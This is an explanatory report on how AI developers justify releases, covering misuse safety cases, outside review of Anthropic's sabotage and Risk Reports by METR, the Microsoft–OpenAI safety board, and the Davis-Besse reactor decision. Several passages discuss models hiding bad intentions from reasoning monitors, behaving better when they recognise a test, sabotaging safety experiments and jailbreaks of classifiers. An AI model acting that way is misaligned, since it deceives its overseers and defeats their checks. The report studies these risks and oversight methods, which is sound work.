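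People who accept the figure of 0.09 could still disagree about the release. The safeguards have removed 95 per cent of the added risk, but the guarded assistant has still raised the total number of attacks from 0.2 to 0.29 a year, an increase of 45 per cent. The developer could truthfully report either percentage. Under Anthropic's 2026 wording, individuals and small teams must not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, and many people would call a 45 per cent increase significant.

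A threshold of 0.1 would allow the release and one of 0.05 would prevent it, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. Whoever chooses has to consider how many people an attack would kill, what good the assistant would do, and whether the people exposed to the risk are the ones who benefit.

### What red-teamers cannot measure

Red-teamers measure how many hours it takes to get past the safeguards. The 5 per cent in the example is the share of attackers who would keep going for that long, so it also depends on experts' estimates of attackers' patience. The four volunteers who beat Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 needed 50 hours on average. If one expert thinks 1 in 50 would-be attackers would put in that much work and another thinks 1 in 5, the first would calculate 0.036 added attacks a year and the second 0.36 from the same red-team result.

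Developers can partly measure how much a model helps. Anthropic compared plans written with and without its model, and OpenAI did the same with quiz scores. But estimating how much a better plan or score raises the chance of a successful attack takes further judgement, since a novice with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory.

Developers have little data on how many attackers there would be or how much damage they would do, so they have to ask experts. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI study, used a pilot survey to ask cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite hacking tools. With that ability widely available, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold.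 The answers show that informed people would take the danger seriously, but there is no record of similar attacks to check them against. Formal methods can test and combine such opinions, but they can't replace the missing record.

Clymer and colleagues are open about how much they rely on expert opinion. In their outline, expert assessment is the only evidence that the test requests are representative and that both the uplift model's assumptions and the experts' own estimates are cautious. The red-teaming is therefore the best-supported part of the case, but it supplies only one of the seven inputs.

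### UK AISI's principles

The example follows a procedure that UK AISI had already recommended to developers. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers and the assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit what users can get from the model, those that limit who can use it, and those that keep the protection working over time.
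3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work, and have outsiders gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

UK AISI also sees value in having outsiders critique the written justification and in publishing it, redacted if necessary. A developer that followed all five steps would leave a much better record than one that published only test scores. But UK AISI does not specify in the principles how much evidence is enough for the fifth step.

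The example safety case was an attempt to fill that gap. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, UK AISI explained that developers could make transparent release decisions if they could set thresholds for the measured effectiveness of safeguards. It described the safety case as one way to connect test results with these decisions, "though not the only pathway", and wrote that some developers may need stricter thresholds than others.

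*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, another GovAI report, suggests a different approach. It notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks for each major form in which they offer a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Evaluators could then combine the results into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. They would not have to guess how many attackers there are each year, but someone would still have to decide which level a given model needs.

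### Arguing for a conclusion

Safety cases were controversial long before AI companies used them. One common objection is confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this among the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's criticisms and links it to the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

*The Nimrod Review* investigated the loss of a Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

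Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects similar trouble in AI. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* quotes him as saying that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects on researchers", because they would be trying to argue that a model is safe. He would rather they collected evidence about the risks, including evidence of danger that other people could understand. Clymer, quoted in the same article, had a more positive experience. Thinking about safety cases made him notice, for instance, that a fault could be too rare to appear in testing but still appear among millions of users.

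In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reply that Greenblatt's criticism describes safety cases done badly. Safety engineers call these "paper safety", documents that only rubber-stamp a decision. A good safety case, they argue, collects evidence about risks throughout development. This is true, but the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with decades of experience writing them, so knowing the right method is not enough. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

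The example misuse case has one good protection against this bias, but only in the red-teaming, where it pays skilled people to prove the developer wrong. The developer could still choose experts who think attackers are few and easily discouraged, and the procedure offers no bonus for proving those experts wrong.

Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI safety cases tend to start too late. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Much of the writing on AI safety cases, by contrast, treats a system as safe because the developer found no serious fault before release. The misuse case continues after release, but it starts with a finished model. Its appendix mentions that developers could remove dangerous material from the training data, although the benefit is uncertain because much of the same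 knowledge has harmless uses. The case does not require the developer to explain why it didn't try this.

They would also have a named risk owner decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, using the British test of gross disproportion. In the misuse safety case, the developer can stop reducing risk once the estimate is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold were 0.1 and a cheap identity check would cut the added attacks from 0.09 to 0.03. The British test would probably require the check, but the safety case would be complete without it.

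### Numbers that look too exact

An estimate such as 0.09 added attacks a year can look more certain than it is. If the estimates of the number of attackers, the share who persist and the help they get could each be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.003 to 2.4. All three errors would rarely be in the same direction, but even a much narrower range would include both safe and alarming results.

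Clymer and colleagues accept this criticism. They call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none. Developers can allow for the uncertainty by choosing pessimistic values. However, if every value is pessimistic, the model will raise so many false alarms that companies may stop taking it seriously.

The main argument for using numbers is that people who avoid them still have to make the same guesses. An executive who calls a risk "acceptable" has assumed something about how many attackers there are and how easily they give up. Stating those assumptions as numbers lets other people dispute them.

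Asking for fewer numbers may still be better. In a LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one reader guessed that asking cybersecurity experts directly for the final risk would work better than asking them about each step of an attack. That would avoid multiplying many small errors. But if one expert answered 0.05 and another 0.5, neither would know what they disagreed about. A developer could ask both kinds of question and investigate if the answers were far apart.

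A single probability also cannot show how good the argument behind it is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that confidence in a safety case can't be reduced to a single measurement. They would look separately at the support for the conclusion, the attempts to refute it, and the doubts that remain. The example chatbot's 0.09 should therefore come with a list of what could make it wrong.

### Assumptions nobody has tested

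Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some are false. They believe a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning any error would overstate the risk. This is harder for some than for others.

The paper assumes, for example, that a fixed number of people attempt an attack each year, and that the assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attack takes. But an assistant known for helping might attract people who would otherwise never have tried. If it raised the number of attempts in the example from 200 to 300, the added attacks would rise from 0.09 to about 0.24 a year, even with equally strong safeguards. The safeguards would keep 95 of the 100 new attackers from getting help, but each of those 95 would still have some chance of succeeding without it.

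Other researchers have dropped this restriction. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) describes nine models of cyber attacks in which AI can also change the number of attackers, how often they attack and how much damage they do. These models are more realistic but need more estimates from experts.

A false assumption does not always ruin an argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes checking each simplification to see whether it is a harmless falsehood, a useful assumption, or a flaw that could defeat the conclusion. In the misuse case, the assumption that attempts are spread evenly over the year is probably harmless, because it hardly affects the yearly total. The assumption that the number of attackers is fixed looks more like a flaw that could defeat the conclusion,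 at least until someone has studied whether capable chatbots attract new attackers.

Outsiders can find such flaws more easily, as a review of a real safety case showed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found that Google had not defined "severe harm" in the document and had supported an important premise with little more than an analogy. The premise was that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so.

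The reviewers found counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion the reviewers used to define severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure is enough to challenge the premise.

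The review was possible only because Google had published its argument, and the reviewers praised the company for doing so. They could not tell whether Google had used the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research.

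## Independent review: the Microsoft–OpenAI safety board and Anthropic's risk reports

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could criticise it, but they had no say over the model it described. Other reviewers have a formal right to approve a release, but that right is of little use if the people shipping the product can go ahead without asking them. A reviewer's independence depends on who they report to, who pays them and what they can see. It also matters whether they see it in time and whether they can stop the release.

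### A test in India

Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, and the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had bypassed this board. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. People had told him that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. He also said that the board did nothing to stop the wider rollout after it found out.

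Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had run small tests that included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

Microsoft has admitted that it tested the model on the public without prior review. Kokotajlo's claim that the board then failed to act rests on his own account. The published accounts don't establish whether the board's rules clearly covered a small test, so Microsoft's staff may have ignored the requirement or thought it didn't apply.

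OpenAI's directors apparently learned of the test by chance. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025) that nobody had formally told them about the missing approval. One director heard about it from an employee in a hallway after a board meeting.

The safety board had more formal power than any of the outside reviewers described below, because its approval was supposed to come before a release. But Microsoft already had the model and could start a test without the board. OpenAI could have enforced the approval requirement by withholding each new model until the board had approved its use. Both companies on the joint board also stood to gain from a successful launch. They could check each other, but nobody on the board had to represent the product's users.

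### Two reviews of one report

Anthropic tried a different arrangement in 2025, in which the reviewers had no vote but could publish their views. They examined a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For instance, a model might tamper with the results of safety experiments. The report dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

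The exercise was a rehearsal for an argument that Anthropic's policy at the time would have required for a more capable model. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company wanted to practise the review as well as the writing. The reviewers were Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose members work for the company but had not written the report, and METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* by the report's lead author, Bowman (2025).

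Both groups could see the full report, including the passages Anthropic removed from the public version. Anthropic also gave METR a draft of the internal team's review and sample data from its tests, and answered METR's questions in writing and on calls. Anthropic asked both groups to comment on the redactions. METR considered them justified, but wanted readers to know more about the redacted evidence on how far Opus 4 differed from earlier models. Anthropic then described the kind of evidence it had shared but kept the details private.

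Both reviews endorsed the report's conclusion, but the internal team disagreed with some of the framing, and METR was more critical of the reasoning. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) sorts its objections by severity. A "minor" issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a "significant" one creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not change the conclusion, and a "critical" one would probably affect the conclusion. METR found no critical issues. Its draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and its final version listed three and nine, largely because Anthropic revised the report in response.

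The three significant issues that remained were:

- Anthropic had relied on the model's written reasoning to reveal bad intentions. METR thought a model could have such intentions without writing them down.
- Anthropic was too confident that the model had not behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested.
- For several kinds of sabotage, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the actions involved. Some might be within reach of current models if a company took no precautions.

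METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of Opus 4's limited abilities and METR's own experience with earlier models. That was a reasonable basis in 2025, but it will not last as models improve. Once a model is capable of doing harm, the argument that it is safe depends more on tests of whether it would try to.

Bowman and colleagues wrote that they largely agreed with the two reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish anyway. The three published documents therefore differ in places. OpenAI has published less than this about its Safety Advisory Group's deliberations.

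### What METR's questions uncovered

The review's most useful result was a correction to something Anthropic had told METR. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. The reasoning is less informative if the company has trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless, since the model could learn to leave out the worrying parts while still acting on them.

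METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment depended on, including that the company had not trained the model in this way. Anthropic first indicated that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report, which acknowledged that "internal miscommunications" had become clear only because of METR's questions (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic had moved away from this kind of training in its newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and said that its work with METR had helped speed up some of the changes.

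This is strong evidence for outside review, because the error concerned a basic fact about how Anthropic had trained its own model. The error didn't require dishonesty. People in different parts of a large company believed different things about its practices, and the team writing the report didn't notice until someone asked for a written answer.

METR was less able to check the answers it received. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but by the time of publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had effectively used for Opus 4. A dishonest developer could probably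 have misled a review like this one, although there is no sign that Anthropic did.

Anthropic also had the right, under a non-disclosure agreement, to read METR's review before publication. METR considered this reasonable because the material was so sensitive. The two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic asked for no changes. A reviewer with more critical findings would want that limit written into the contract.

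The timing was the greatest weakness. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, METR formally began work on 20 August, and the reviews appeared on 28 October, so they could not have delayed the launch. By October Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, to which the report did not apply. Bowman said the exercise took about six months and that he wanted future ones to be much faster.

For the same reason, the pilot provides little evidence of how reviewers behave under pressure. The policy did not require the report for Opus 4, and no launch depended on its conclusion, so the internal team could criticise its colleagues' work without costing the company any sales. The team might have been just as critical with a release waiting, but the pilot did not test this.

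### Who decides under the current policy

Anthropic turned the pilot into a regular procedure in its Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still current in mid-November, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released and some it uses only internally. Anthropic must describe the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

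Anthropic's experts write the report and collect comments from inside the company and usually from trusted outsiders. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it and decided on any plans that depend on it.

The exception is that decisions in which marginal risk plays a major role need the explicit approval of the board and the trust. If Anthropic finds that the industry's models pose a high risk and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', say how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

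The extra approval is a sensible check, but it is required only when marginal risk plays a "major" role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of interpreting the policy. The officer is also one of the two people whose decision may need approval, and so has a large say in whether it does.

### When outsiders must review

Anthropic calls outside review of its Risk Reports an experiment and says it will "work toward" making such review a regular practice. Its policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances.

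| Situation | Outside review | Who must approve the report |
|---|---|---|
| No model has reached the threshold for automated AI research | Optional | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| A model has reached it, and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need | Compulsory | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| A model has reached it, but readers can judge the conclusions from the public report | Optional | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
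| The Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review | Compulsory, in public or in private | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Marginal risk plays a major role in the decision | No additional requirement | The two officers, the board and the trust |

The threshold for automated AI research is very high. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. A chatbot that could help a novice build a biological weapon, but could not do the work of Anthropic's researchers, would not reach it, so Anthropic could judge the chatbot's safeguards sufficient without outside review unless the trust asked for one.

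Anthropic also decides whether a model has reached the threshold. In February 2026, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Whether outside review is required therefore depends partly on the kind of internal judgement that outsiders should examine.

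The test for redactions is better designed, because the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each find that a report leaves out too much. At least 200 employees must also receive the full report, so they can object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received it. Anthropic narrowed the rule because some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

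The power to request a review, which the trust gained in April 2026, may matter more than the automatic rule. The trust can ask for a review of a whole report or a single section, so it could have outsiders examine only the case for the biological safeguards. It also has to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, which is a check on any temptation to pick agreeable ones.

### Rules for the reviewers

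The reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic promises to look for reviewers with an incentive to be candid, and says these should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

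That last condition matters because even a reviewer that takes no money from a company may need its goodwill to see its next model, and so may hesitate to publish something that would end the relationship. But the condition excludes only complete dependence, and few organisations have the expertise to do this work without regular access to the leading developers.

Outside reviewers see everything in the sections they review, apart from material that Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and Anthropic asks them to put any disagreements in a public report. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

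These rules give reviewers more freedom than METR had in 2025, but reviewers still receive the Risk Report only after the two officers have approved it. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may require this later, though even then the officers would already have made their decision.

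The policy also does not require Anthropic to answer a harsh review, strengthen its safeguards in response or hold back a model. The reviewer's influence depends entirely on how the public, the staff, the board and the trust react.

### What happened when METR disagreed

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Its internal reviewers had already seen the redacted text, but Anthropic said only that some external reviewers would see it later. METR (2026) published its review in March. It assessed both the February version and a revised version that Anthropic had sent on 3 March, and explained in an appendix how its two reviews differed. This is a good way to keep a record because readers can see which criticisms Anthropic addressed and which remained.

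METR then reviewed the part of Anthropic's first full Risk Report on whether models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The quotation comes from the updated version of the review, which METR (2026) says was meant to account for the changes Anthropic planned to make.

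An independent expert with access to unpublished material found that Anthropic had not made a strong argument for safety. Anthropic's conclusion could still be right, but the policy is based on the idea that developers should make such arguments, and it attached no consequence to the expert's finding.

This makes the publication of METR's view more important. An internal committee with the same opinion might have sent a memo to the chief executive, and nobody outside the company would have known. The public can now ask Anthropic for a better argument, although it can't compel the company to give one.

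METR has also gained more control over what it publishes. Some earlier arrangements required it to submit its evaluation reports for approval. The agreements for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of risks from the use of AI inside several companies, gave the companies no right to approve publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement, but warned that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

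### Evaluators inside the company

An outside reviewer who receives only a finished report relies on the company to know what to include. One remedy is to let the reviewer work inside the company. METR (2026) wrote in its June progress report that one of its researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. An Anthropic employee had started the collaboration.

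In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such arrangements permanent. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for embedded third-party evaluators, and Anthropic committed to having them whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

Embedded evaluators could solve the timing problem because they would see a model during development. They could also talk to the people who do the work, as METR wanted to do in 2025. But evaluators who spend a year in a company's office make friends there and may come to share the staff's view of what is normal. The promise would be most useful if the evaluators' own organisation employs them, rotates them, and can publish their findings without the company's approval. To be more than observers, they would also need a right to be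 heard before a release.

Governments have also started to ask for outside checks. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor and a board committee for each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and in October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Illinois has gone further by requiring audits by law, so a company cannot abandon them just because its circumstances have changed.

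An audit may check only whether a company followed its process, not whether it reached a sound conclusion. Anthropic already promises to commission a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but specifies that the review will cover procedure and not "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the right people received the Risk Report on time without assessing whether the safeguards were good enough.

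### Knowledge and pressure

The case for relying on insiders is that they know far more than outside reviewers. Bowman said his team had spent most of its time asking hundreds of people who would notice if a model did something strange, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. The work also revealed a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking, which affected two or three of the nine routes to sabotage in the report. No outsider could learn all this in 30 days. Insiders can also fix a problem on the day they find it.

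But insiders also have gaps in their knowledge. Anthropic's staff were mistaken about their own training methods until METR asked. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, the company disclosed in its second Risk Report that it had missed a gap in its safeguard classifiers for eleven months. The discovery led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

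Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company had revealed some alarming information it did not have to disclose, and that he was somewhat reassured, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers of a company's own report have to make that assumption, but a reviewer with full access can check it.

The other concern about insiders is that they are under pressure to favour a release, because of their salaries, their friendships and often their hopes for the company. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its rules for outside reviewers, which no employee could meet. The company tries to protect staff who object. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, at least one board member receives any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements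 to stop people raising safety concerns. During the 2025 review, METR asked whether anyone had made such a report in connection with sabotage risks, and Anthropic said nobody had. This could mean there was nothing to report or that people preferred to keep quiet.

Neither the Indian test nor the pilot directly shows an internal reviewer giving way to pressure. Even so, the argument for outside review is stronger, because a company can inform outsiders much more easily than it can make its employees independent. It can give outsiders documents, interviews and a desk, but employees will still depend on it for their living. Insiders should still do most of the investigating, since they know where to look. Outsiders should mainly demand evidence for the most important claims, and they need to finish before the chief executive decides.

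## The Davis-Besse reactor: a disputed safety judgement at the US nuclear regulator

In November 2001 staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to let a reactor that probably had cracked parts run for another seven weeks. The owner later inspected the reactor and found a hole the size of a pineapple in its steel lid. Two public watchdogs then went through the NRC's files and interviewed its staff, so much more is known about this decision than about any AI release.

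Congress created the NRC after critics attacked its predecessor for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety (Schaefer, 2002, *Regulating the NRC*). The agency must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and it can act against a plant when it does not have "reasonable assurance" that the plant is safe. These phrases are no more exact than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize".

### Cracks in the lid

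Davis-Besse is a reactor on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, owned at the time by FirstEnergy. Hot, pressurised water cools the fuel inside a steel vessel. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction but can corrode carbon steel. The vessel's lid is six inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless lining, and 69 nozzles for the control rods pass through it. If a crack ran all the way round a nozzle, the pressure could eject the nozzle, and cooling water would pour out. If the emergency systems then failed, the core would probably melt.

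In early 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running partly round its nozzles. The NRC asked the operators of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. According to the NRC Inspector General's report, *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), staff chose the date for practical reasons. The deadline gave operators five months to arrange a shutdown, but no calculation showed that inspecting by 31 December was safer than inspecting by 5 January.

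By mid-November only FirstEnergy was still holding out, wanting to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002. The evidence was against waiting, since the other six operating reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracks. FirstEnergy sent photographs from earlier inspections, but they were too poor to settle the matter. Its own analysis suggested that one to nine nozzles were leaking, and its licence required it to shut down within 30 hours if even one leak was confirmed.

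On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superiors a draft order to shut the plant by the end of the year. He wrote that without the inspections, adequate protection of the public "cannot be assured". The agency's lawyers raised no objection, and the order went to the commissioners five days later. It would have been the second order of its kind in the NRC's history, after one in 1987 that closed a plant where control room staff had been sleeping on duty.

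### Two votes on one day

On 27 November an NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February instead of the end of March and to inspect every nozzle then. Until that date it would run the reactor slightly cooler, keep its backup systems available, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling.

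Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met the next day to discuss the offer. An associate director first asked them to choose between accepting it and going ahead with the order, and three people voted for the order. He then asked whether they thought a nozzle would fail, or another serious event would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed this was unlikely.

Staff could agree on the second question much more easily. The draft order rested on FirstEnergy's failure to show that the plant was safe, whereas the second vote was on whether staff expected an accident. An engineer could put the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000, and so not expect one, but still consider that risk far too high for a nuclear reactor. The change also shifted the burden of proof from the company to the people with doubts. If an AI company asked the members of a committee whether they expected a new model to cause a catastrophe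 within the next few months, they would almost always all say no.

The director then asked the three dissenters whether they were comfortable with the outcome. They said they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent. The agency dropped the order. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critique by NIRS, quotes staff as reporting that "sufficient information is available to justify operation" until 16 February.

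### The hole in the lid

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February as agreed. Inspectors found cracked nozzles, but the damage was less than the NRC's cautious estimates. In March, workers discovered that boric acid had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel beside one nozzle, leaving less than half an inch of stainless steel lining to hold back the water. The lining had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative office.

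The NRC's engineers had been right about the cracks, but the plant was in serious danger from corrosion of the lid, which they had not considered. One of them told the Inspector General that the corrosion "was not on the radar screen". The acid had probably been corroding the lid for several years, so a December shutdown would have revealed the same hole and spared the public seven weeks of risk.

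In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), called judging the decision by a hole that nobody knew about "Monday-morning quarterbacking". A sound decision can indeed turn out badly. But in the same memorandum he argued that the inspection had vindicated his staff, because the cracks were no worse than they had predicted. That defence also relies on what was found after the decision, so it is open to the same objection. A fairer test is whether the staff's reasoning was good enough given what they knew in November 2001.

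### Five principles, three sets of answers

The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant that might be unsafe. Staff borrowed a guide written for a different purpose, deciding whether an operator may change the terms of its licence. It sets out five principles for decisions that take account of estimated risk. The plant should:

- meet current regulations
- keep several independent barriers against a release of radiation, known as defence in depth
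- keep enough margin between normal conditions and failure
- add little to the risk of damage to the reactor core
- monitor the parts in question

The guide did not rank these principles or specify what to do if a plant failed some of them. Staff assessed Davis-Besse against them in September and again in November 2001. The agency did not publish its reasons until December 2002, and NRC (2004) summarised them in a reply to GAO.

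| Principle | September 2001 | 30 November 2001 | December 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations | Met | Not explicitly met | Met |
| Defence in depth | Not met | Not explicitly met | Met |
| Safety margin | Not met | Not explicitly met | Met |
| Small increase in risk | Not met | Met | Met |
| Monitoring | Not met | Not explicitly met | Not relevant to so short a period |

In September staff found that the plant failed on barriers, margin and monitoring because the inspection rules did not require operators to remove the insulation above the lid, so nobody could be sure of seeing every nozzle. Staff also thought the risk estimate was close to unacceptable and highly uncertain.

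In September, staff judged that the plant met only one of the five principles, compliance with the regulations. By late November they doubted that it complied, and the only principle they counted as met was that the increase in risk was small. GAO could not find out why they changed their minds about compliance. The NRC later replied that staff had believed the plant complied. GAO also found no formal analysis of how FirstEnergy's offer affected any of the five principles.

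The NRC explained its decision in writing a year after making it and nine months after workers found the hole. It described all three barriers against radiation as intact and reliable, although the hole was in one of them, the reactor vessel. This presumably records what staff believed in 2001, but an explanation written so late cannot show which arguments they relied on. An AI developer that wrote its safeguards report a year after launch would have the same problem.

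### One chance in 18,500

The risk estimate had two parts. NRC staff put the frequency of a nozzle failure that would drain cooling water at 0.02 a year, or one in 50. FirstEnergy supplied the probability that such a failure would damage the core, 0.0027, or about one in 370. Multiplying the two gives the added risk of core damage:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500

Earlier estimates for Davis-Besse put its ordinary risk of core damage at between 0.00004 and 0.000066 a year, so the suspect nozzles roughly doubled it. For the seven weeks in question, the NRC calculated a probability of about 1 in 200,000. (Taking seven fifty-seconds of the yearly figure gives nearer 1 in 140,000.)

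Under the borrowed guide, the NRC would generally refuse a change that added more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk. It would consider an increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 only with further analysis. GAO found that the yearly rate was more than five times the limit. The NRC replied that this rate was only an intermediate step. Nobody had proposed running the plant for a year, so the agency averaged seven weeks of extra risk over twelve months and got about 5 in a million, which is below the limit.

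The NRC was right that seven weeks of exposure is less dangerous than a year. But under its method, an operator could keep asking for seven more weeks and have each request approved, until the plant had run all year at a risk rate the guide would normally rule out. A series of short trials of an AI model could be approved in the same way if reviewers judged each one alone. GAO also found that staff had used the yearly rate when they briefed managers before the decision, and it found nothing in the files to support the agency's later account.

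The bigger problem was the estimate's uncertainty, which staff did not calculate. Three engineering professors who advised GAO thought the margin of error would have been so wide as to make the estimate of questionable value. The estimate also covered only nozzles that broke off because of cracks running around them. It left out corrosion and lengthwise cracks, which rarely break a nozzle but let water escape.

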